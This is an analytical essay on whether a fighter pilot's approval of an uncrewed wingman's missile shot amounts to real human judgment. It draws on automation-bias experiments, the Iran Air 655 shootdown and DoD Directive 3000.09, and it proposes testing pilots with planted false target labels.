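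Whether the pilot has 30 seconds for the checks depends on the range of each side's missiles. Suppose the wingman can usefully fire from 70 kilometers and the enemy from 50. The aircraft take 33 seconds to close those 20 kilometers, so the pilot can finish the checks and still let the wingman fire first, with 3 seconds to spare. If the enemy's missile reaches as far as the wingman's, the enemy could fire during the checks. The wingman can slow the approach by turning side-on to the target. Then only the target's own speed closes the distance, which shrinks by 9 kilometers in 30 seconds instead of 18. But a radar in the wingman's nose may lose sight of the target during the turn.

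When there are several targets, the pilot may not have time to check them all. If four hostile tracks approach together and the pilot spends 30 seconds on each in turn, the last check ends after two minutes. By then the aircraft would have closed 72 kilometers, more than the distance between them at the start. The pilot therefore has to check the most doubtful tracks and accept the other labels unchecked, or share the work with the early-warning crew. A display that showed which labels were based on weak evidence would make it much easier to choose which tracks to check. Jensen said that managing the drones already puts a heavy mental load on the pilot, though he expects it to fall as the software improves.

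Waiting to shoot puts fewer people at risk when the wingman is uncrewed, because the aircraft nearest the enemy has nobody in it. Suppose the 30-second radio question raises the chance of losing the wingman by 10 percentage points. At roughly $30 million per drone, that costs an average of $3 million per shot. The question prevents 3 mistaken shots in 100. If those shots would have destroyed F-35As, which Breaking Defense prices at about $83 million each, it saves about $2.5 million per shot in aircraft, slightly less than it costs. But in every 100 shots, it also saves three friendly pilots from being shot down, with ten more drones lost.

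The calculation leaves out the harm an enemy could do if the delay let it escape, and in a large battle that harm could reverse the answer. Still, when a crewed fighter is in front, a delay adds to the risk to its pilot's life, so a pilot who sends an uncrewed wingman forward has less excuse for skipping a check than fighter pilots have had in the past.

### After the missile leaves

In the earlier example, a missile fired from 70 kilometers takes about 58 seconds to reach the target. The pilot approved the shot based on where everyone was at the start of those 58 seconds.

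Some aircraft has to keep tracking the target and sending corrections to the missile. The Kizilelma did this with its own radar. When the track comes from another aircraft, as it did in Australia, the corrections may depend on that aircraft's sensor, the data link and the wingman, although in principle any aircraft that can communicate with the missile could send them. If the enemy cuts off the corrections by jamming the link or shooting down the wingman, the missile flies on toward the target's last predicted position. Suppose the corrections stop 20 seconds before the missile arrives, and the target then begins a hard turn with a radius of 3 kilometers and flies straight after a quarter circle. The target ends up about 5 kilometers from the predicted position.

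The missile's own radar then has to find the target. A radar beam 10 degrees wide, a plausible figure, is about 2.6 kilometers across at a distance of 15 kilometers. It would miss a target 5 kilometers to the side of where it was expected, and if the missile searches more widely, it may find some other aircraft. The missile can't distinguish friends from enemies, so it could hit a friendly aircraft even if the target was correctly identified and the shot correctly approved.

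Other aircraft also move while the missile is in flight. A friendly fighter at 300 meters per second covers about 17 kilometers in 58 seconds, so any friend within that distance of the expected meeting point at launch could be close to it when the missile arrives. A display that marks only the friends near the target's present position can leave out some of these aircraft. The software could instead draw a circle with a 17-kilometer radius around the meeting point and warn the pilot about every friendly or unidentified track inside it. In a crowded sky this would produce many warnings, but the software could remove many of them if it had the friends' planned routes.

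If someone discovers a mistake, the attack is easiest to stop before launch, when a single message to the wingman is enough. After launch, the controlling aircraft has three options in principle. It can stop sending corrections, which may make the missile miss, although the missile's radar could still find the target. It can send false corrections that steer the missile away. Or it can command the missile to destroy itself, if the missile accepts such a command.

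All three work best before the missile's own radar takes over. If that happens 15 seconds before impact, a person has about 43 seconds to learn of the mistake, decide and act. In the Gettysburg shootdown, the battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass without ordering a ceasefire.

As far as is publicly known, none of the four air-to-air tests included an attempt to call off a missile in flight. The Air Force promises human control of "the platform", meaning the drone, at all times, but it has not said publicly whether the pilot could still call off the missile after release. A person is therefore certain to have control only until the missile is released.

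## How people use an identification supplied by a machine

Before launch, the pilot may accept a wrong label on the target, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when a computer marked a Tornado as a missile. The pilot may also reject or misread correct information, as the lead F-15 pilot may have done in 1994 when he discounted a Black Hawk's brief friendly reply.

Psychologists call it automation bias when a person relies on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion when a person ignores a machine despite good evidence that it is reliable. A single bad outcome proves neither, because a pilot who accepts a label from a machine that is right 99 times in 100 may have decided reasonably even if that label turns out to be wrong. To detect either bias, researchers need to observe many decisions made with a machine whose error rate they know.

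### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants first did five practice rounds, learning after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants did not know that the advice was wrong about half the time.

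People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The predicted chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it and that those who learn more come to understand its limits.

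Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

These rates include changes that corrected a mistake, so they measure how readily people changed their minds rather than how often they were misled. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are good at the task.

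Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the earlier group.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer and the public had an 18.2 percent chance, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their rate is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent). The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description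 made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between the cadets and the public to military education and experience with AI. That explanation is plausible but not established, because they could not assign people to West Point at random. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

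The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, the public in 45.1 percent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 percent. These figures are probably too high. The paper counts 1,592 trials for the public, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 1,560). If the count covers all of those rounds, it includes some in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

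### When a soldier's aid reports "unknown"

Infantry soldiers have a small version of IFF. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device can report only "unknown".

As with IFF on aircraft, a missing reply is weaker evidence that a target is hostile when friends often fail to answer. A soldier with an unreliable device should therefore look for more evidence in the target's uniform or weapon before firing.

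Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people make this adjustment, in experiments that Bryant (2009) summarizes in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defense research report. They used how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends to calculate how well each person told the groups apart and how ready that person was to shoot. They then compared that readiness with the ideal for the device and mix of targets to see whether the person relied on the device too much or too little.

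Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability from experience. Their trust in the device depended on how reliable they believed it was, and their use of it depended on their trust, so a wrong belief could lead to wrong shots. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they trusted and used the device more appropriately.

A second experiment varied how participants activated the device and how it gave its answer. These changes affected how much people trusted it but generally not how they used it. A pilot's stated trust in a wingman's software therefore does not reliably predict what that pilot will approve.

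Expectations can matter as much as the device. In another experiment in Bryant's summary, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to shoot. When the instructions described a general threat, the reservists reported more enemies but did not become significantly better at finding the real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies.

### Iran Air Flight 655

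On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, even though the ship's computers were recording the airliner's altitude correctly. The Vincennes had Aegis, the same air defense system as the Gettysburg. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The department was judging its own people and had no access to the airliner's flight recorders, but its investigators could compare the Vincennes crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

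The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack around July 4. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark.

Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. local time, 27 minutes late. It climbed normally inside a civilian airway, and its transponder sent a civilian code, 6760, throughout the flight. The Vincennes detected it 87 kilometers away, heading toward the ship. The sailor who supervised identification checked the airline schedule but did not find a match for the late flight.

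#### The F-14 report

About three minutes after takeoff, the same sailor announced a possible F-14. The airliner had no Mode 2 transponder, but his IFF panel had briefly shown a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

The investigators traced the mistake to the way the panel worked. The sailor had selected the airliner's track as the plane left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the zone from which the panel accepted replies stayed near Bandar Abbas unless he moved it by hand. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, with help from weather that carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis never attached that reply to the airliner's track, where the only code was 6760.

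The announcement spread through the combat information center, and another crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the large displays. When one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometers away, some of the crew judged from the code and the flight path that the aircraft was an airliner. Their captain also considered it no threat to his ship.

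The Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and the investigators thought he was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

#### The descent that did not happen

Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 37 kilometers unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited, partly because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At about 28 kilometers or a little less, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, Rogers decided to fire.

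The tapes show that the airliner never stopped climbing before the missiles hit.

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported by the crew after the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Civilian 6760 | Military 1100 and civilian 6675 |

The small readouts at individual consoles showed the correct height. The large displays could not show height, so anyone using them had to look elsewhere or believe what other people said. The officer who advised Rogers on air defense had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. He later explained that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on that officer.

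Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about 15 kilometers from the ship, and everyone aboard died.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had been so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered whether he had simply called out distances that others took for heights, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Distance shrinks as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would sound like a descent. One crew member also misremembered the airliner's height as 7,800 feet, which it reached only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell.

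#### How much the error mattered

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, arguing that an unidentified aircraft flying from a military airfield toward a ship in battle would probably have seemed hostile anyway. All three considered Rogers's decision reasonable given what he had been told, and no one was disciplined.

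Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case in which a crew rejected a machine's correct identification of an airliner, but Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Aegis recorded the height and the civilian code correctly, and a person had to infer from them that the aircraft was an airliner. The code alone didn't prove this, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes too.

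The crew trusted the machine enough to accept an IFF reply that came from another aircraft, but then believed a colleague's account of the altitude without looking at the readout. An F-22 pilot could repeat the second mistake by acting on a controller's excited voice while the display shows something different. Telling people to trust machines less would not prevent that mistake and might make it more likely.

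The investigators recommended an option to show height on the large displays and an IFF panel whose reply zone would follow the selected track. They also wanted crews to practice with drones that flew like airliners close to simulated attackers.

### What carries over to a fighter cockpit

In the experiments with pictures, people had their own view of the aircraft before any advice arrived, whereas the F-22 pilot often has only the label. A cadet could reject bad advice after noticing that the wings were the wrong shape, but a pilot 70 kilometers from the target cannot see the wings. The cadets' 8.3 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often pilots would approve a shot at a mislabeled friend. Even a well-trained pilot might accept nearly every wrong label if there is no other evidence to distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

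Training should still help when the pilot can check the identification. A pilot knows how IFF fails and where friendly aircraft are supposed to be, which is more relevant than a cadet's general knowledge of AI. Research on this task has begun. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines how the accuracy of an interface's recommendations affects the trust of the person directing uncrewed wingmen. The experiments with soldiers suggest that such studies should also count wrong approvals, since trust and behavior can differ.

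The experiments put participants under realistic time pressure, with 10 seconds at most to answer, but hesitating did not put them in danger. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so time may explain only part of the difference. Aboard the Vincennes, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. A pilot directing two wingmen while avoiding enemy missiles could be similarly distracted.

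Errors are also much rarer in real use than in the experiments. No air force would buy software that was wrong half the time, and its users would soon learn to ignore it. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If 1 percent of hostile labels are wrong, a pilot who sees 50 of them in training has a 61 percent chance of never seeing a wrong one, and would then have no reason from experience to check the next.

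Combat may not correct the habit. Participants in the practice rounds learned at once whether they were right, but after a shot beyond visual range, the pilot may see only that the track has ended, whether the aircraft was an enemy or a friend. Success in combat can also teach a pilot to skip the checks, because a pilot who approves ten correct labels without checking gets the same ten successes as one who checks them all, and gets them sooner.

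The experiments with pictures also could not measure errors in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning, since participants always had to respond to an aircraft. A pilot might approve a shot because the software has not reported a friend near the target, although the software may have lost that friend's track.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

#### Showing how reliable the label is

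Telling people an aid's true reliability has the clearest support, which comes from experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. The main drawback is that somebody has to know that reliability. The chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy also changes with the mix of friends and enemies, so a figure measured in one exercise could mislead a pilot in the next battle.

Showing a wrong confidence figure may do more harm than showing none. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target detection task with an imperfect aid, which was presented as an expert or a novice with 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence. Participants were more willing to follow the aid when it was presented as a highly confident expert. If double counting has inflated the percentage on a pilot's display, the pilot will be more inclined to accept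 a label that should be checked.

A third Canadian experiment, *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011), compared ways of showing soldiers how reliable the aid's answer was. A graphic that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies. Participants also used the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both reliability and identity than when the two appeared separately.

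Cockpit designers could apply the idea by fading the hostile symbol when the evidence behind it is weak. A pilot with forty tracks on the display might then overlook a faint symbol that marks a real attacker. The soldiers had one target at a time, so their results don't show how large that risk is. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the symbol bright and fading only a ring around it.

#### Showing where the label came from

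A list of sources, unlike a percentage, could reveal double counting. Experiments usually test transparency more broadly, as any information about how an aid reached its advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), more transparency helped people use an automated aid accurately, but feedback about whether their trust matched its performance did not help further. If that holds for pilots, showing them the evidence for each target may help more than telling them in a debriefing that they trust the software too much.

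Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the advice for themselves. For a pilot, that favors a short list such as "wingman radar, 20 seconds ago; no IFF reply; no other source" over a paragraph about the software's reasoning, though even a short list takes a few seconds to read.

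#### Asking for the person's view first

Another remedy is to hide the machine's label until the person has made an independent identification. The pilot then has to look at the evidence, and any disagreement with the machine becomes visible. Horowitz and Kahn had every participant make an identification before seeing the advice, so their experiment shows how people behave under this order but not whether it helps. Testing that would require a second group that saw the advice first.

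Their results show that answering first is not complete protection, since even the cadets sometimes dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. Answering first could also make people defend a bad first guess, just as the Vincennes crew held on to the F-14 identification after better evidence was available. It works only if the person has something to base an answer on. An F-22 pilot whose own sensors have not detected the target can only answer "unknown". The software could then show the label with a reminder that the pilot has no independent evidence for it. This takes a few seconds and would at least keep the pilot from mistaking the label for a second opinion.

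## How to tell whether an approval was a judgment

A pilot who knows only a target's label can approve a wingman's shot and still comply with American policy. People disagree about whether such an approval counts as a judgment. The disagreement is mostly about what the pilot must know beforehand, and measurement could settle part of it.

### What American policy requires

The main rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the word has to be flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The strongest example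 is probably a ship facing twenty incoming missiles, because some would get through if a person had to study each one before the ship could fire.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them and time the shot. A wingman that attacks the one track its pilot picked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if software alone classified that track as hostile.

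Most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. No Pentagon organization had tried to pass this review before the policy was revised in 2023, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. A program therefore has a good reason to keep the pilot's approval in the design, whether or not it prevents any mistakes.

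The directive is fairly strict about advance permission. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. If a pilot allowed a wingman to attack any hostile track that entered a block of airspace in the next ten minutes, nobody would have selected those aircraft, and the wingman would probably count as autonomous. But the directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review, including those that defend deployed drones against "materiel targets" while an operator supervises. Under this exemption, a wingman might be allowed to fire to defend itself or another drone, with the pilot able only to veto the shot. That depends partly on whether a crewed fighter counts as materiel, a term the directive leaves another Pentagon document to define.

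The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a defense official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that there always is one (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Air Force's promise that a person will release every CCA weapon is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could presumably change that promise without violating the directive.

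The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems".

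His question points to a gap in the 2023 directive, which does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Fusion software aboard an unarmed early-warning aircraft may therefore fall outside the directive, even when the software's label is the only evidence for a wingman's shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its testing rules would cover the fusion software.

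Congress may also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

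### The case for asking more

Many critics of this policy prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Their best argument is that a person who picks an option without understanding it controls very little. Pressing "approve" beside a symbol is a choice, but it doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

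The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants stricter rules than the United States does. In 2021 it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and for human supervision with enough time to intervene. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a wingman that attacks one approved track seems to fall outside these proposals. The reasoning behind them still applies, because the laws of war place duties on people, including the duty to verify a target, and people can carry out those duties only if they know enough about the target and the weapon.

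Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a more concrete standard in a 2015 primer. Under it, people should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon should also be tested and its operators trained. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision, and he is one of the researchers behind the experiments with aircraft pictures.

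In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the further condition that it must be possible to trace what a system does to at least one person who understands both how it works and their own moral responsibility for it. In the F-22 example, the pilot knows when the wingman will fire but not why the track is hostile. The early-warning operator may know the reason but not the timing, so perhaps neither of them knows enough alone, though together they do.

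"Meaningful" can be as vague as "appropriate". If it requires certainty, no shot beyond visual range would qualify, including those that pilots of crewed fighters have taken for decades, but if it requires only that somebody was informed about something, every shot would. People don't even agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

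### The rubber-stamp argument and the replies

Some critics think the approval itself does harm. A pilot who can't see the target, has a few seconds to decide and has only ever seen correct labels will approve nearly every shot, so the approval prevents almost no mistakes. But when a label is wrong, investigators will find a person who pressed a button, and that person will take the blame. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they may protect the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers from the force of a crash.

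The argument is strong on identity but goes too far when applied to the whole decision to shoot. A pilot who can't check whose aircraft the target is may still refuse the shot because a friendly fighter is crossing behind it, and that is a real judgment about whether to fire now. Before blaming the pilot, an investigator should ask which of these decisions the pilot was able to make.

Defenders reply, correctly, that pilots have long fired on a controller's word. Major General Jobe's comparison of the drone to an extension of the fighter's weapons bay supports their view, because it makes the wingman's shot an ordinary shot from a different place. But the precedent justifies relying on another person's evidence together with one's own, and it is a poor defense of relying on a label whose evidence nobody in the conversation knows. Under the 1991 rule, a controller's agreement was only one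 of three requirements. Controllers can be wrong, as the Black Hawk case showed, but a pilot can ask one "How sure are you?" and hear hesitation in the answer.

Software that combines data from several sources may identify aircraft more accurately than a person can, and in some situations it probably already does. The Vincennes's systems recorded the airliner's altitude correctly while its crew got it wrong. If the software is more accurate, a pilot who replaces its answer with a guess will usually make things worse.

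But a pilot with weaker evidence can still catch some of the software's mistakes, provided the two err in different cases. A pilot who knows very little about radar signatures may remember from the briefing that a tanker is due back on this route, and that may be enough to expose a false hostile identification that four sensors missed. How often this happens has to be measured, and can't be inferred from a general claim that machines identify aircraft better.

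In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, wants people to keep the lethal decision in ground combat but similarly concedes that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where there is less clutter and sensors can tell objects apart more easily. The air is simpler than a city street, but shooters still misidentified the Tornado, the Black Hawks and the Super Hornets, which sensors had detected in such airspace.

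### Questions about the approval

The five questions below give an assessor something to look for, which the terms "appropriate" and "meaningful" do not. Most of the questions apply to a single shot as well as to a whole system.

#### Did the pilot have evidence beyond the label?

For an approval to be a judgment, the pilot needs evidence that was not already used to produce the label. The missing IFF reply that the Patriot crew saw in 2003 does not count, because the label was already partly based on it. An assessor therefore needs a record of what the software used, which the Senate committee's bill would require, and a record of what the pilot saw and heard, which cockpit recordings might supply.

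One way to apply the test is to ask the pilot what would have made them refuse. "A friendly position report within five kilometers" is a good answer if the display could have shown one. If the pilot can't name anything the cockpit could have shown, the pilot was only endorsing the label.

Ramos's account shows how hard this can be even for an experienced leader. In August 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the soldiers to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts showed that enemies were near, but perhaps not exactly where they were. The snipers and machine gunners may have been watching the same movement. If so, three reports that seemed to agree contained only one observation of the people the soldiers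 fired at. Ramos's decision was wrong, but it was still a judgment because he weighed the evidence. The questions test whether a person made a judgment and don't test whether it was correct.

#### Was there time to use it?

An assessor can compare how long the pilot took to approve the shot after the label appeared with how long a check takes. If the quickest check takes 3 seconds and the pilot approved after 1 second, the pilot did not check, unless they had been watching the track before the hostile label appeared. A pilot who approves 12 tracks in a minute has an average of 5 seconds for each, which is enough for a new IFF interrogation but not for a radio call.

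Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 gave a similar warning about military AI in general (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For wingmen, the pace is partly a design choice. Software could show the pilot a probable target two minutes before it comes within range, instead of waiting until the shot is ready. But having time doesn't prove that anyone used it, as the Vincennes case showed.

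#### Did the pilot know which systems were failing?

An assessor should list every relevant fault anyone in the force knew about and mark the ones the pilot had heard of. Aboard the Gettysburg, the new shift did not know about the IFF malfunction. A captain or pilot who believes a broken instrument works can hardly judge the evidence well.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon's interface to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". For a wingman, this would probably cover the drone, its missile and its data link, but it might not cover an IFF interrogator on the early-warning aircraft 200 kilometers away, though a fault there could have caused the hostile label. The services must also train operators to understand the limits of a system's autonomy, but a pilot can't learn from training that a component failed that morning.

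#### Could the pilot refuse without penalty?

Several things can make it harder for a pilot to refuse a shot than to approve it. The commander may have ordered the attack, and the pilot may control only its timing. Squadron mates may think a pilot who refuses is timid. The display may require one press to approve and four to refuse, or the wingman may fire unless the pilot objects. An assessor can check for all of these, for example by comparing how often pilots are criticized in debriefings for refusing and for approving.

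The enemy can also make refusal dangerous, and no rule can remove that danger. The Patriot crew believed that a missile would reach them within a minute. A person in that position has little real freedom to refuse. An uncrewed wingman eases this pressure, but if the pilot refuses, the enemy may still kill someone else, and a pilot who expects to answer for that death will find it hard to say no.

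### Do pilots refuse more often when the label is wrong?

A pilot could pass all four tests above and still approve everything. So the assessor also has to compare how often pilots refuse when the label is wrong with how often they refuse when it is right.

Suppose that software labels 1,000 tracks hostile and 50 of them are friends.

| What the pilot does | Friends saved | Enemies let go | Friends among the approved targets |
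|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Refuses 10% of all labels at random | 5 | 95 | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Refuses 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones | 40 | 95 | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| Refuses 96% of wrong labels and 40% of right ones | 48 | 380 | 2 of 572 (0.3%) |

A pilot who approves everything saves no friends. Refusing at random puts 100 refusals on record, which looks more careful, but it lets 95 enemies go and leaves an approved target as likely to be a friend as if the pilot had approved everything. The pilot who refuses 80 percent of wrong labels also lets 95 enemies go but saves 35 more friends than the random refuser, because this pilot can tell wrong labels from right ones. The most cautious pilot saves another 8 friends but lets another 285 enemies go.

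By refusing shots, the pilot who saves 40 friends and lets 95 enemies go reduces friendly aircraft losses if each escaped enemy destroys fewer than 0.42 friendly aircraft on average. The same skill helps less when the labels are better. If only 10 of the 1,000 tracks are friends, this pilot saves 8 and lets 99 enemies go, and the break-even point falls to 0.08. This supports the case for fused identities, because with good enough software even a skilled pilot's refusals could lead to more friendly deaths than they prevent. But if the pilot holds fire for 20 seconds, checks again and then approves, many of those 95 enemies won't escape.

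Commanders could easily misread these results. Of this pilot's 135 refusals, 95 (70 percent) blocked shots at real enemies and look like mistakes when reviewed in a debriefing. A commander who counted only those might press the pilot to refuse less, and would then lose the 40 friendly aircraft that the other refusals protected, without knowing why.

#### Planting wrong labels

Testers can measure the two rates in a simulator, where they know the true identity of every track, by planting tracks falsely labeled hostile. The rates can't be measured in combat, because nobody may ever learn who was in an aircraft that the pilot spared. Airport security does something similar to the simulator test when software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

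The planted mistakes should resemble real ones. A tester might swap the labels of two tracks that cross, or let a gateway return one radar report as two. A pilot could detect these mistakes by noticing the recent crossing or that the two reports always change together. Testers should also include some wrong labels that leave no trace. Pilots can catch those only by luck, so the results show how much information is missing from the cockpit, while results for the detectable mistakes show how well pilots use the information they have. Testers should score the two kinds separately, because a combined score would count missing information as pilot error.

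Wrong labels must also be about as rare as in real use. At 5 percent, a test needs many tracks. Twenty-five pilots who each judge 40 tracks would meet 50 wrong labels between them, two per pilot. If they refuse 40 of the 50, the true rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. With only 10 wrong labels and 8 refusals, it could be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. (Both are 95 percent confidence intervals, and both would be wider if some pilots are much better than others.)

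Testers could also show the same recorded flight to two groups, with the track marked "hostile" for one and "unknown" for the other. If 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second approve the shot, the label accounts for most of the first group's approvals. A good label should influence people, so some gap is acceptable, but it becomes a fault if it is just as wide on tracks where the other evidence points to a friend.

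Live exercises are more realistic because they involve real radios, fatigue and aircraft that arrive late. They also add a danger, because a false label could spread over the data link to people who aren't part of the test. Testers would have to confine the false label to one pilot's display, keep live missiles off the aircraft, and have a safety controller watch the true picture.

In any test, pilots know that nobody will die if they refuse, and they may guess that the examiner has planted a wrong label. Both would make them refuse more often than in combat. Pilots would be less likely to suspect a planted label if examiners planted a few in ordinary training flights instead of in a special test week. They would also see some wrong labels before they meet one in war.

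#### What has been published

No publicly known evaluation plan for American uncrewed wingmen includes such a test. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon says little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons. The directive requires realistic operational testing. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must also verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. A semi-autonomous wingman does not need that review. The military service fielding it must still certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, but the directive sets no limit on how often a trained operator may approve a wrong label.

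The directive also requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability, but only for "the performance of autonomy", not the person's performance. The White House ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. Officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see how those methods treat the human decision.

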